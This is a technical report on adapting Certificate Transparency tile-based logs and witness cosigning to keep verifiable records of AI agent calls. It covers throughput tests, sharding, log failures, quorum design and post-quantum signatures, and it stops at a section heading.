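A five-byte field can number about 1.1 trillion entries. That is plenty for certificates, but a single log under the medium load would run out of numbers in about 18 months, and one under the large load in less than six days. A format for agent records should have a longer field.

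A Sunlight server keeps only the tree's right edge, the last tile at each level, in memory. For a log of a billion entries, that is a few files, so a server that crashes can restart after downloading them. If it crashes after uploading new tiles but before signing a tree head that covers them, readers ignore those tiles.

Sunlight keeps the latest tree head in a small separate database to stop two servers from signing different trees for the same log. A server can replace that tree head only if it is still the one the server started from, so a second server fails instead of signing. According to Sunlight's manual, anyone who can alter this database can make Sunlight sign a split view, but altering the tiles can at most stop the log from working. A company using this design would therefore need to protect the database as carefully as its signing key, but could put the tiles on cheap storage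 run by someone else.

The names tiles extension offers trimmed copies of certificate entries. Valsorda tried it on one log in August 2025, and the compressed names tiles were more than 20 times smaller than the compressed tiles of full entries. Valsorda expected this to bring the bandwidth for running a log below one gigabit a second. By the end of that month, Let's Encrypt's Sunlight logs also had names tiles. But no tree head covers these files, so a reader can't check that they match the entries, and C2SP warns other transparency systems not to copy the idea.

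### Let's Encrypt's trial and the browsers

Let's Encrypt ran three Sunlight logs, named Twig, Willow and Sycamore, for a year and submitted every certificate it issued, which made up a majority of all publicly trusted certificates. One server comfortably handled submissions for each log, and McPherrin reports that the logs recorded the certificates quickly and correctly and were rarely unavailable. The trial shows that tiles can handle the web's real volume of certificates. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a log fails, because browsers didn't trust the logs yet and Let's Encrypt left their timestamps out of its certificates.

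Four days after Sunlight's announcement in March 2024, Andrew Ayer, who runs a certificate monitor, reported that at least ten of the new logs had signed the wrong root hash for an empty tree. The software used 32 zero bytes, but RFC 6962 specifies the SHA-256 digest of an empty string. The error was harmless in practice, but nobody could withdraw the signatures, so Valsorda said that operators who wanted browsers to accept their logs would have to start again with new keys.

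Chrome began to count timestamps from tile-based logs in March 2025, if the certificate also had one from an older log. The announcement, DeBlasio (2025), *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, described the older-log requirement as insurance, because none of the new software had run under a full production load. Chrome also required the new logs to add entries within a minute, and Apple sets the same limit for tile-based logs.

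By November, Chrome had accepted tile-based logs from three operators, and many of the big monitors could read them. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping the requirement for an older-style log. Under the proposal, certificates could rely on the change from mid-March 2026 at the earliest. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* no longer contains that requirement, but it still requires timestamps from at least two log operators.

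Let's Encrypt made its older logs read-only in December 2025, as McPherrin (2025) announced in *Let's Encrypt Oak Logs going Read-Only*. By then, many other certificate authorities were using Sycamore and Willow. In September 2026, Let's Encrypt's documentation listed only tile-based logs and described the older ones in the past tense.

Other log operators are moving more slowly. Cloudflare launched five tile-based logs in July 2025 but also a new log of the older type for 2027, according to Valenta (2025), *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*. Its older-type log for 2026 had 5.5 billion entries and was still growing by about 610,000 an hour, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Certificate Transparency for Cloudflare 'Nimbus2026'*. TrustAsia kept its Trillian logs and in May 2026 added a separate program that repackages their entries as tiles, so that caches can serve most requests. Chrome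 said in 2025 that it had no date for ending support for the older type.

Tiles have also become the archive format for retired logs. *Archiving Certificate Transparency Logs* (Valsorda, 2025) proposed converting old logs to tiles and uploading them to the Internet Archive. In January 2026, Google turned off its own copies of old logs and directed readers to the archive (Boneff, 2026, *An update on Google-hosted Mirrors*).

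### Using tiles for agent records

The tree, tiles and tree heads work the same way whatever the entries contain, so a company that wants to log agent calls could build on Tessera, which transparency.dev's *Tessera v1.0 is here* describes as generally available. The certificate format is a poor starting point because its entries have fields for certificates and their issuers, and its replies carry signed timestamps meant for browsers. In the discussion of names tiles, Valsorda agreed with Martin Hutchinson that new kinds of log shouldn't imitate the certificate format.

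Some of the savings also depend on features of certificate logs. Compression shrinks files of certificates by 60 to 70%, but it doesn't shrink digests, which look random. Caching helps when many monitors read the same entries, but an agent log may have only a few readers, such as the two companies and an auditor. For a log like that, the main benefits of tiles are that the company doesn't have to run a database for readers and that anyone can copy the log by copying files.

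The manufacturer can download all of the supplier's hash tiles, so that in a dispute it could still build proofs for its own calls if the supplier took the log offline. If the supplier logs 200,000 entries a day, the download is 6.4 MB a day, or about 2.3 GB a year.

Sunlight's single-server design is harder to adopt for logs of agent actions. Valsorda designed it for 99.5% availability, or up to 50 minutes of downtime a week, which is acceptable because certificate authorities can submit to another log in the meantime. If a supplier has only one log, its agents would have to stop during an outage, or queue their entries and continue without proofs. To avoid this, the supplier could pay for a standby server or arrange to use a shared log as a backup.

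Privacy needs the most care, because the files are meant to be public. Jeroen Massar pointed out in the same discussion that many companies use private certificate authorities for internal systems to keep the systems' names out of public certificate logs. For agent calls, the log operator could publish the hash tiles and require a login for the entry bundles, since witnesses and most proofs need only the hashes. The leaf hashes are safe to publish if every entry includes something that outsiders can't guess, such as a salted digest.

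However, a login controls access only to whole bundles. In a log that several companies share, a bundle may contain one entry from the manufacturer and 255 from other companies. If the entries are small records with tool names and times, anyone allowed to download the bundle can read them all. A shared log should therefore hold only salted digests, or give each company its entries one at a time through a server that checks who is asking.

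### Finding an entry

Tiles let a reader fetch an entry only by its position. Merklemap's *Static Certificate Transparency* criticises this limitation, calling retrieving a proof by hash the most fundamental operation of a certificate log. The limitation matters less to a submitter who saved the position given in the log's reply. The supplier can also send the position to the manufacturer.

An auditor who knows only when a call took place can use old tree heads to narrow the search. Each tree head records the log's size at the time, so those from 14:00 and 15:00 show which positions the log filled in that hour. In a log with 2.3 entries a second, an hour covers about 8,300 entries, or 33 bundles.

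Finding every call by one agent or to one customer requires an index, a separate table that maps names or call IDs to positions. Sunlight already keeps an index, which it uses to avoid logging the same certificate twice. It takes 29 bytes per entry: 16 for a shortened hash, five for the position and eight for the time. With entries of that size, an index for the medium load would grow by 58 GB a day, nearly as much as the digests.

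The size is manageable, but the supplier could leave the $9,400 quote out of its index, and the proofs for the other quotes would still be valid. Seo Suchan raised this objection to names tiles, warning that domain owners would rely on them to find bad certificates even though a log could omit any name. Suchan suggested adding the names tiles to the main tree as entries, so that monitors that read the whole log could check them. Valsorda replied that the intended readers didn't check proofs anyway, so they wouldn't check this either.

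Suchan's idea suits auditors of agent calls better because they would check. Every hour, the log operator could publish an index of that hour's entries and log the index's digest. Anyone allowed to read the entries could rebuild the index and compare digests. If the operator gave readers different versions, at least one would not match the logged digest. Someone still has to rebuild the indexes, which at the medium load means reading about a terabyte of 512-byte records a day, or about 100 MB per log if the load is split equally among 10,000 logs.

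Emirdag's check for gaps in sequence numbers takes less work and also applies to an index. If the index returns an agent's records 1,041, 1,042 and 1,044, the auditor knows to ask for 1,043. The auditor has to request all of the agent's records for the period, not just the quotes to one customer, and would still miss records omitted from the end. None of this works if the log holds only digests, because they don't show which agent made a call. The index then has to come from the companies' private databases, and the best check on the supplier's list is the manufacturer's own list of the same calls.

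## Measuring what one log can absorb and when to split it

With tiles, caches and file servers handle most reads, so the log's own server is free to add entries. The number of entries it can add each second determines how many logs the medium and large loads need.

### What the load tests measured

Google's engineers tested Tessera, their library for tiled logs, on several kinds of storage. Transparency.dev's *Tessera Storage Performance* gives these results:

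| Storage | Duplicate filter | Writes a second | Average time to integrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored NVMe drives (fast solid-state disks) | on | about 10,000 | 3.1 s |
| Mirrored SAS hard disks, 12 cores | off | about 2,900 | 6.0 s |
| Mirrored SAS hard disks, 12 cores | on | about 1,600 | 3.2 s |
| Free-tier Google Cloud machine | not stated | over 1,500 | 1.2 s |
| Google Cloud, 100 Spanner units, one server | off | over 3,000 | not stated |
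| Google Cloud, 100 Spanner units, one server | on | over 800 | not stated |
| Google Cloud, 300 Spanner units, two servers | on | over 5,000 | not stated |

Spanner is Google's cloud database, and 1,000 units equal one Spanner server.

The displayed rates for the disk and free-tier tests are 30-second averages. In the NVMe test, the log held about five million entries, only eight minutes of writing at that speed. The load generator ran on the same virtual machine as the log and made at most 20 reads a second.

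A less busy log would probably have a shorter delay than 3.1 seconds. The load generator could keep 30,000 submissions waiting at once, and a log that adds 10,000 a second takes three seconds to clear that many. On the free-tier machine, with at most 600 submissions waiting, the delay was 1.2 seconds.

TesseraCT, Google's certificate log built on Tessera, also has to check certificates and sign timestamps. According to Transparency.dev's *Introducing TesseraCT*, the log took up to 1,700 submissions a second on Google Cloud and 10,000 on local disks. Existing certificate logs receive about 300 a second.

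IPng Networks, a small network operator, ran its own tests of TesseraCT on a Dell server with 20 cores and 512 GB of memory, with setup advice from a Google engineer. TesseraCT reached 12,000 submissions a second on local solid-state drives, with two other machines generating the traffic. IPng considered 8,000 writes alongside 4,000 reads a second safe. With object storage and a MySQL database instead of local files, the safe rate was only 400 a second, which the log sustained for a few hours.

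IPng's *Certificate Transparency - Part 2 - Sunlight* (2025) reports that Sunlight reliably handled about 4,400 submissions a second on the same server. It was nearly as fast with object storage, where it made about a quarter as many storage requests as TesseraCT. The choice of software and storage can therefore change one machine's capacity by a factor of 20 or more. Transparency.dev also quotes IPng as reaching 18,000 entries a second with Tessera, but doesn't give the settings.

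None of these results include the wait for witnesses, which TesseraCT didn't support when IPng tested it. They also don't show how a log performs after months at full speed. IPng has since run both programs in production, but on ordinary certificate traffic. Transparency.dev's *Releases* for TesseraCT describes a problem that a short test would miss. The default clean-up of partial entry bundles keeps pace with only about 2,500 entries a second, and an earlier version didn't delete them at all.

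### What limits the rate

Each tree has only one sequencer, the process that assigns positions. Tessera can run on several servers, but *Running production-grade logs safely with Tessera* (Boneff and Ng, 2025) describes the second server as a reliability feature, "not a performance one". Extra servers can still help receive and check submissions, which may be why throughput in the Google Cloud test rose from 3,000 to 5,000 writes a second when Google added a server.

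The bottleneck differs between TesseraCT and Sunlight. At 12,000 submissions a second, TesseraCT used 18.5 of the server's 20 cores, while the drives had spare capacity. Sunlight reached its limit well before it used all the cores. The slowest 1% of writes to its duplicate index took at least 838 milliseconds under heavy load, up from 2 milliseconds under light load, so the index was probably a large part of what limited it.

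Duplicate filtering slows the log because the log has to look up every entry separately, while it can write entries to the tree in batches. On Google's hard disks, turning the filter on cut throughput by nearly half. Tessera's filter also runs slightly behind the log, so it can miss a duplicate that arrives soon after the original.

Certificate logs need a duplicate filter because anyone can resubmit a public certificate. Salted digests of agent calls repeat only when a submitter retries, so checking the last ten minutes of entries should be enough. At 10,000 entries a second, that is six million digests, or 192 MB before indexing, which fits easily in memory. A duplicate that arrived later would waste 32 bytes and slightly inflate the count of calls, but both copies would still prove the same message.

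### How overload appears

Suppose a log that can add 10,000 entries a second receives 12,000. The queue grows by 2,000 a second, and after five minutes it holds 600,000 entries. A new entry then waits a minute, even though the log is still adding entries at its maximum rate.

IPng saw the start of this with Sunlight. At 100 submissions a second, 99% of them waited no more than 0.21 seconds. When IPng offered about 10,000 a second, the 99th-percentile wait rose to 1.9 seconds. At 15,000 a second, the number of entries added by each tree head became uneven, with one adding 10,000 and another only 217.

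Tessera limits the queue by rejecting new submissions with a "retry later" response when too many are waiting. The submitter has to store the rejected entries in the meantime. Agents should also wait a random time before retrying, or thousands of them will retry at once and overload the log again.

A counterparty can detect a slow log from outside by submitting a test entry every minute and timing how long the log takes to include it. A recent tree head isn't enough evidence that the log is keeping up, because an overloaded log may still sign one every second while its queue grows.

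### How many logs the reference loads need

Taking 10,000 entries a second as one log's capacity, the loads need this many:

| Load | Average traffic | Peak traffic | Peak traffic, logs at half capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| Large | 232 | 695 | 1,389 |

The last column is the most realistic for planning because it leaves room for readers, failed machines and traffic above the expected peak. The free-tier machine could handle the small load, even at its peak of 347 entries a second.

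Most companies would need only one log, but very busy services such as Salesforce would need more. Salesforce's upper limit of about 130,000 entries a second would require 13 logs on average and about 39 at peak.

A log can run out of disk space and need splitting before it reaches its speed limit. IPng's *Certificate Transparency - Part 3 - Operations* (2025) describes a production server with four 3.84 TB drives, which hold about 7.7 TB after redundancy. At 10,000 entries a second, 512-byte records and their hashes would fill that space in 16 days. If the entries were bare digests, filling it would take about four and a half months.

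### Splitting by time, company or call

Operators split certificate logs by time, so each log, or shard, accepts only certificates that expire within a fixed period, usually six months. A company could similarly start a new log for agent calls every month, and anyone who knew a call's date would know which log to check. This limits the size of each log but not the write rate, because all new entries still go to the same log.

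Splitting by company gives each company its own log, so an auditor looking for the valve quote knows to check the supplier's log and the manufacturer's. This divides the total load well, but doesn't help when a single company produces more entries than one log can absorb.

A busy company can split its entries by a hash of the call's identifier:

```
log number = SHA-256(call identifier) mod 16
```

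This spreads the entries almost evenly across 16 logs, and anyone with the identifier can work out which log to check. But finding every call from one customer or a given day requires searching all 16.

Hashing can also put a negotiation's price request, quote and acceptance in three different logs, with nothing to prove which came first. Hashing an identifier for the whole negotiation keeps them in one log. To order events from different negotiations, the company could add the tree heads of all 16 logs to a small additional log every second. That would usually establish the order to within a second or two.

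A busy service should probably combine all three methods by running its own logs, starting a new set each month, and using a hash to assign each identifier to a log. If it needs more logs, it should add them at the start of a month, because going from 16 to 32 mid-month would send half the identifiers to a different log. It also has to publish a list of its logs, or it could show an auditor 15 and hide the sixteenth. Each new log should begin with the final tree head of the one it replaces. Every extra log gives witnesses more tree heads to check.

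Submitters make mistakes when logs change. In December 2025, agwa.name's *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* reported that 16 authorities had mishandled the move to new half-year logs or to the tile-based interface, and some or all major browsers rejected the resulting certificates. GoDaddy issued 5,079 certificates with timestamps from logs that covered the wrong dates. Software that submits agent calls should choose the log automatically, and the log should reject entries that belong in another log.

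### Reading as the second limit

At the medium load, a monitor needs 0.74 MB a second (6 megabits) to follow bare digests and 12 MB a second to follow 512-byte records. An ordinary office connection can handle either. At the large load, the digests take 74 MB a second and the records take 1.2 GB a second, which nearly fills a 10-gigabit link.

The monitor also needs spare capacity to catch up after an outage:

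```
catch-up time = time offline ÷ (download speed ÷ arrival rate − 1)
```

A monitor that can read entries twice as fast as they arrive recovers from a day offline in another day, but one that can read only 10% faster than they arrive needs ten days. The public certificate search site crt.sh fell far behind on new entries in October 2024, when its servers slowed down. In January 2025, Sectigo, which runs the site, said in *Backlog on monitored logs* that it had temporarily stopped reading two Let's Encrypt logs while it worked through the backlog.

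Serving those monitors is easier. A log that adds 8,000 entries a second fills about 31 bundles a second, so the 4,000 reads a second in IPng's test would be enough for about 128 monitors if each request fetched a full bundle. Few agent logs will have that many monitors reading every entry. With 512-byte records, 128 monitors would download 4.2 gigabits a second in total, so the network would probably become a problem before the number of requests did.

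### Keeping and deleting old entries

Merklemap, a certificate monitor, puts the total number of web certificates since 2013 at over 18 billion. The medium load would produce that many entries in nine days and 730 billion in a year. A year's entries would take up about 400 TB as 512-byte records with their hashes, or 47 TB as bare digests.

A retention limit stops this from growing forever, and the simplest way to apply one is to delete whole logs. When the 2025 certificate logs closed, operators first stopped submissions and then archived the files. IPng planned to copy two logs in the week after they closed, remove their submission servers a week later, and publish the copies (van Pelt, 2026, *Halloumi2025h2 and Gouda2025h2*). Let's Encrypt said it would keep its closed tile-based logs online until at least the end of February (McPherrin, 2026, *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes*).

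The timing of a log's shutdown needs coordination. When Valsorda announced in *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* that a closed log had gone offline in January 2026, the monitor operator Andrew Ayer pointed out that Chrome still listed it as usable. For agent calls, the companies should agree on a deletion date that comes after their deadline for disputes.

A log can also prune (delete) its oldest entries and keep running. Benjamin and colleagues plan for this in Merkle Tree Certificates, so that a log's size depends on how long it must keep entries rather than on its age. The log must still keep a few hashes that summarise the deleted part, at most one per level of the tree. For 730 billion entries, that is no more than 40 hashes, which are enough to build proofs for all the remaining entries.

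After the deletion, the log may no longer be able to prove that its current tree extends a tree head the manufacturer holds from before the cut. The manufacturer should therefore request a consistency proof to a newer tree head before the deletion date, and save the inclusion proofs for any calls it may need later.

### How certificate logs have failed

Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which ended the log's service life. The most common causes were database problems and accepting certificates before adding them to the tree. Ayer estimates that waiting until the tree head is stored before replying, keeping data in tiles and guarding against configuration mistakes would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures.

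A single flipped bit caused one of the few log failures that those measures wouldn't have prevented. In June 2021, Ayer's monitor downloaded 65.6 million entries from DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log, rebuilt the tree and got a different root from the one the log had signed. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) recounts that Ayer traced the mismatch to one entry and tried flipping each bit of its hash until the result fitted the tree. A hardware fault or a cosmic ray had probably changed the bit before the log signed the tree head. DigiCert couldn't repair the log, because it would have had to find a different entry that matched the corrupted hash or sign a second tree head for the same tree size. The log stopped taking certificates, but websites weren't affected because their certificates also had timestamps from other logs.

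If a bit flips in a stored entry after the log has hashed it, the operator can restore the entry from a good copy, as *Handing random bitflips* explains. A flip before or during hashing is worse, and error-correcting memory, which IPng uses, reduces that risk. A log could also hash each entry twice and compare the results before signing, though this would add one hash computation per entry.

DigiCert's overload in March 2025 developed more slowly and was more avoidable. Blevins (2025), in *DigiCert working to address log issues*, reports that new entries were arriving at two to two and a half times the earlier rate, partly because somebody was submitting large numbers of existing certificates to logs without rate limits. The database behind one log, Nessie, could do 10,000 disk operations a second but needed at least 20,000. Performance problems began on March 3. On March 17, Google reported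 missed deadlines, but DigiCert's staff checked the next day and saw no major problem. They didn't act on further alerts because nobody was clearly responsible for the job and few of them knew the software.

By the end of the month, Nessie had accepted entries that were still missing from its tree days later, and DigiCert retired it and two other logs. Nessie failed at about 880 million entries, a size that a log taking 10,000 entries a second would reach in about a day. Google then advised operators to stop accepting submissions as soon as a log misbehaves, since a short outage does less harm than accepting entries and failing to add them on time. Replacing a certificate log takes about 100 days because browsers have to test and distribute the new one, so companies that log agent calls should agree on spare logs in advance.

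TrustAsia's logs recovered from a similar surge. In *TrustAsia CT2025A and CT2025B MMD Violations*, Ayer (2025) reported in July that one log still hadn't added a certificate to its tree almost 44 hours after accepting it, though the limit is 24 hours. TrustAsia hadn't noticed, because its delay measurements had frozen under the load and its other alerts only checked that the log was still adding entries. It suspended submissions within 15 minutes of receiving an email about the problem, installed faster disks and reopened about 11 hours later. Every missing certificate that Chrome's monitoring had found reached the tree. TrustAsia's log now suspends submissions automatically when the queue gets too long.

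Missed deadlines are harder to define for logs that reply only after adding an entry. Ayer (2026), in *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature*, found entries whose timestamps implied a delay over the limit, but the log operator said it had never sent a receipt for them. Ayer argued that the signed tree head was sufficient proof, while Boneff questioned whether the same rule should apply to this kind of log. A contract for agent calls could avoid this dispute by measuring the delay from when the submitter sends the entry.

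Records can also disappear before they reach any log. The certificate authority Certainly found during its annual audit that 5,868 certificates from April 2026 had incomplete or missing records in its ordinary audit log. Nearly all came from a load test that issued 280 to 360 certificates a second, which was too fast for the operating system's logging service. An agent's software could lose entries in the same way, and the tree would still verify. A company can catch this within a day by comparing the number of calls through its gateway with the number of entries added to its log.

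## Having witnesses cosign each tree head

However a company splits its logs, every log needs witnesses to cosign its tree heads, or it could still show readers a split view. *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, from the cryptography specification project C2SP, describes how a log gets a cosignature.

### What the log sends and what the witness checks

The log sends the witness a single web request. It contains the size that the witness last saw, a consistency proof from that size to the new one, and the new tree head. With most of the proof and the signature cut, the specification's example looks like this:

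```
old 20852014                                    size the witness last saw
PlRNCrwHpqhGrupue0L7gxbjbMiKA9temvuZZDDpkaw=    first hash of the proof
...                                             more hashes

example.com/behind-the-sofa                     name of the log
20852163                                        new size
CsUYapGGPo4dkMgIAUqom/Xajj7h2fB2MPA3j2jxq2I=    new root hash

— example.com/behind-the-sofa Az3grlgt...       the log's signature
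```

This log has added 149 entries since the witness last cosigned a tree head. The witness keeps a list of the logs it serves, with their public keys. It makes these checks:

| Check | Reply if the check fails |
|---|---|
| The log is on the witness's list | 404 Not Found |
| The signature matches the log's key | 403 Forbidden |
| The old size is no larger than the new size | 400 Bad Request |
| The old size is the last size that the witness cosigned | 409 Conflict, with the witness's size |
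| The consistency proof is valid | 422 Unprocessable Entity |
| If the size hasn't changed, neither has the root hash | 409 Conflict |

If everything passes, the witness saves the new tree head and only then returns its cosignature.

The log's record of a witness's latest tree size can become outdated without anyone cheating. Suppose the log sends a tree head for 1,200 entries and the witness saves it, but the connection drops before the cosignature arrives. The log's records still put the witness at the previous size, 1,000, so its next request starts with "old 1000". The witness replies with a 409 and the number 1200. The log then builds a proof from 1,200 and tries again, which adds one round trip. A log that has no record of a witness's size can send an old size of zero and get the right one from the reply.

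A retry wouldn't help a supplier that had swapped its quote. The witness may also keep the rejected request, and the supplier's signature on it could serve as evidence of the attempt.

The witness has to compare the old size and save the new one as a single step. Otherwise, two requests that arrived together, for 1,200 and 1,205 entries, could both pass the check against 1,000. If the witness saved 1,205 and then overwrote it with 1,200, it would lose its record of five entries it had already cosigned, and the supplier could replace them. Restoring a witness from an old backup would have the same effect.

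### Reading a cosigned tree head

A cosigned tree head is the original tree head with at least one more line for each witness. In an example from the companion specification, *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, the witness's line begins:

```
— witness.example.com/w1 jWbPPwAAAABkGFDLEZMHwSRa...
```

The text after the name decodes to three fields:

```
8d66cf3f            short ID of the witness's key
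00000000641850cb    time: 12:25:47 UTC on March 20, 2023
119307c1245a...     the signature, 64 bytes
```

The witness states that, at that time, this was the largest consistent tree it had seen from this log. The timestamp is useful in a dispute over dates because, if the tree head covers the supplier's quote, the quote's digest existed by 12:25:47, whatever time the supplier wrote in the entry.

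A log can add extra lines to its tree heads, but the newer of the two cosignature formats doesn't cover them. A company that wants witnesses to timestamp something else, such as the digest of an hourly index, should therefore log it as an entry.

Readers decide which witnesses they trust and how many must have cosigned, a rule called a quorum. Valsorda's keyserver, which looks up people's encryption keys, uses three witnesses and requires two of them. Google, the VPN company Mullvad and Geomys, which runs the keyserver, each operate one. Valsorda also describes a rule of 3 out of 10 operators, where any one of an operator's servers can cosign on its behalf. In the same file format, with invented names, that rule would look like this:

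```
group op1 1 op1-europe op1-america      either of this operator's servers
...                                     nine more groups like it
group all 3 op1 op2 op3 op4 op5 op6 op7 op8 op9 op10
quorum all
```

The log uses this file to select which witnesses to request cosignatures from, and readers use it to check the result. haydentherapper proposed the same two levels for Sigstore's client configuration.

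### The load on each witness

Witnesses never receive the entries, so a tree head that covers a million new entries costs them about as much to check as one that covers a single entry. The number of requests depends only on the number of logs and how often they publish:

```
requests per second at each witness = logs ÷ seconds between tree heads

10,000 logs ÷ 10 seconds = 1,000 requests a second
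```

If those logs shared the medium load evenly, each would hold 73 million entries after a year, and a consistency proof would need at most 28 hashes, or about 1.3 kB in the protocol's text encoding. A request and its reply would total about 1.6 kB with today's usual signatures, or 8 kB with the quantum-resistant ones described below. Each witness would therefore handle between 13 and 64 megabits a second, which is modest for a server.

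If witnesses cosigned every entry separately, each witness would have to handle 23,148 requests a second for the medium load and 2.31 million for the large one. With batching, each witness would handle 1,000 requests a second for either load, assuming 10,000 logs that each publish a tree head every ten seconds. Publishing tree heads every second would raise the rate to 10,000. A million companies with one log each would raise it to 100,000, even at ten-second intervals.

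Splitting one busy service across several logs adds much less load. If Salesforce used 39 logs, they would add about four requests a second. A company that already collects its logs' tree heads in a small additional log could ask witnesses to cosign only that log's tree heads. Readers would then need two inclusion proofs, one from the entry to its log's tree head and one from that tree head to the cosigned one. They would also have to check that each log's successive tree heads were consistent, because the witnesses wouldn't have done it.

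IPng limits its staging witness, a pre-production service, to 100 requests a second and has load-tested it to 600 a second with 50,000 logs. The 10,000 logs in the example would need ten times the limit and 1.7 times the tested rate. Each log could get a cosignature every 17 seconds at the tested rate, or every 100 seconds at the limit.

Public witnesses seem to expect logs to publish tree heads less often than every ten seconds. IPng's witness accepts logs from two public lists. The lists' names give their planned capacity, which is 4,000 logs and 10 requests a second for one, and 40,000 logs and 100 requests a second for the other. Both work out to one tree head per log every 400 seconds. Valsorda registered the keyserver for 1,440 requests a day, or one a minute. A log that published a tree head every ten seconds would make 8,640 requests a day.

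These limits don't seem to come from the protocol. Each request needs a few dozen hashes, one signature check, one small database write and one new signature, so a witness with paying customers could probably handle 1,000 requests a second on ordinary hardware.

### Getting several witnesses to sign the same tree head

A quorum needs several cosignatures on one tree head, which is difficult if the tree head changes often. In Blauzvern and Dahlberg's *Witnessing for high-traffic log* (2024), an exchange on the Sigsum mailing list, Blauzvern explained that Sigstore's log didn't batch its entries at the time, and its tree head changed so often that two witnesses were very unlikely to see the same one. If a log changed its tree head 20 times a second and two witnesses each fetched it at a random moment in the same second, they would get the same one 5% of the time.

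Sigstore had worked around this by publishing a "stable" tree head every five minutes for witnesses to sign, but that is a long wait for someone who wants a cosigned proof immediately. Blauzvern wanted to keep the wait close to one second because ten seconds would probably be too long for users' software.

Dahlberg, from Sigsum, described two remedies. Under Sigsum's plan, the log would pick its current tree head every 5 to 10 seconds, collect as many cosignatures as it could, publish the result and start again. A witness that hasn't answered in that time is probably offline, so a longer wait would gain little. In the alternative, the log would stop collecting as soon as it had enough cosignatures, such as 3 of 10, and immediately start on its next tree head.

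In either design, an entry that arrives just after the log has picked a tree head has to wait for the next one. If collecting cosignatures takes up the whole cycle, the average wait is half a cycle for the log to pick a tree head that covers the entry, plus a full cycle for the cosignatures:

| Method | Length of cycle | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 10 s | 15 s | 20 s |
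| Fixed window | 5 s | 7.5 s | 10 s |
| Continuous cycle | 0.5 s | 0.75 s | 1 s |

Half a second is plausible for a continuous cycle. A round trip between California and Europe takes about 150 milliseconds, which leaves 350 for the witness to check, save and sign. Because of the quorum, the log also waits only for the third-fastest of the ten witnesses.

But half-second cycles would undo most of the savings from batching if every company wanted them. With 10,000 logs, each witness could get 20,000 requests a second, almost as many as if it cosigned every entry of the medium load separately, because a log that gets 2.3 entries a second adds only about one per cycle. Continuous cycles make more sense for a few busy logs that many companies share.

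A fixed window collects more cosignatures because every online witness has time to respond. That helps if readers have different quorum rules. Dahlberg also considered the continuous cycle more complicated to build, and nobody had tried it with this protocol at that point.

Working software has since adopted ideas from both projects. Sigstore says Rekor v2 publishes a tree head about every two seconds, and it expected cosignatures to add a few more. Its release notes list witnessing as a new feature of version 2.0.1, from November 10, 2025. Most people who sign software through Sigstore don't benefit yet, because the public service still uses version 1 by default.

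Tessera combines the two methods. Debian's *append_lifecycle.go* starts a new tree head on a timer, every ten seconds by default, then asks all the witnesses to cosign it and publishes it as soon as a quorum has answered. An entry therefore waits about five seconds on average for the timer, plus the cosigning time. Valsorda reports that cosigning adds less than a second for the keyserver, which uses a one-second timer. The figure is encouraging, but that service has little traffic and only three witnesses, so the result doesn't show how witnesses would respond under the load of 10,000 logs.

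If Tessera can't get a quorum within five seconds, it doesn't publish the tree head, and agents have to keep waiting for their proofs. An optional setting lets it publish anyway, but the developers intend this only for early adoption and plan to disable or remove it. Logs of agent calls shouldn't use this setting, because a supplier could block its own connection to the witnesses and blame the missing cosignatures on an outage.

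### Larger signatures for the quantum era

The 64-byte signature in the example uses Ed25519, a common scheme. Anyone with a large enough quantum computer could break it and forge cosignatures on any tree. C2SP recommends that new deployments use the quantum-resistant ML-DSA-44 instead. Hayden-IO writes in *Add ML-DSA-44, SHAKE256 algorithm identifiers* that cryptographers generally consider ML-DSA-44 sufficient, and that the larger versions of ML-DSA are mainly for special cases such as government requirements.

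The new signatures are about 38 times as large:

| | Ed25519 | ML-DSA-44 |
|---|---|---|
| Public key | 32 bytes | 1,312 bytes |
| One signature | 64 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
| Log's signature and three cosignatures | 256 bytes | 9,680 bytes |

At the medium load, saving the four ML-DSA signatures with every entry's proof would take 19 TB a day, almost as much as logging every event in full. Companies should instead save each tree head once for all its entries, which takes 84 MB a day for a log with a tree head every ten seconds. A later tree head also covers all the earlier entries, so once disputes about the exact order of events are no longer likely, companies could keep just one tree head an hour, cutting this to about 230 kB a day.

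Transparency.dev's *TrustFabric and Post-Quantum* reports that Tessera already accepts ML-DSA keys, that Google's staging witnesses return ML-DSA-44 cosignatures, and that some Tessera logs use both.

### The public witnesses in late 2026

An earlier network consisted of 15 small devices called ArmoredWitnesses, which Google's TrustFabric team gave to custodians around the world. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* acknowledges that all 15 depended on one team's reputation, so they counted as one witness for anyone who distrusted that team.

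The current Witness Network collects witnesses from separate organisations and maintains public lists of logs for them to serve. When Valsorda added the keyserver to the testing list in 2025, a handful of witnesses began serving it. IPng runs a testing and a staging witness, Google TrustFabric runs a development and a staging witness, and Geomys and Mullvad run at least one each. Three more, called remora, smartit and rgdd-1, are listed in Transparency.dev's release notes for TesseraCT. That makes at least nine witnesses, but some share an operator, so a rule that requires 3 of 10 separate operators would be hard to set up with them.

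Few witnesses are ready for companies to rely on. IPng's production witness has no launch date, and Google is still preparing its own. Google warns that it may reset its development witness without notice, which would erase the history the witness is supposed to keep. Google and Geomys monitor their staging witnesses, but a failure doesn't page anyone. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* adds that staff have to unlock the keys by hand whenever the machine restarts. Google invites anyone who needs a guaranteed level of service to get in touch.

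Published uptime figures are also lacking. Geomys' *Witness Uptime Monitoring* offers a test that anyone can run, but gives no uptime percentage. The test sends a witness a tree head and checks for a fresh signature. Geomys recommends alerting only after a witness has failed from every test location for 15 minutes. A log that publishes a tree head every ten seconds would publish 90 in that time.

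A witness rejects any log that isn't on its list, so a company that starts a new log every month should also register each one well before the changeover. IPng's staging witness updates its list every 17 minutes and the Geomys one every 15.

### Readers who trust different witnesses

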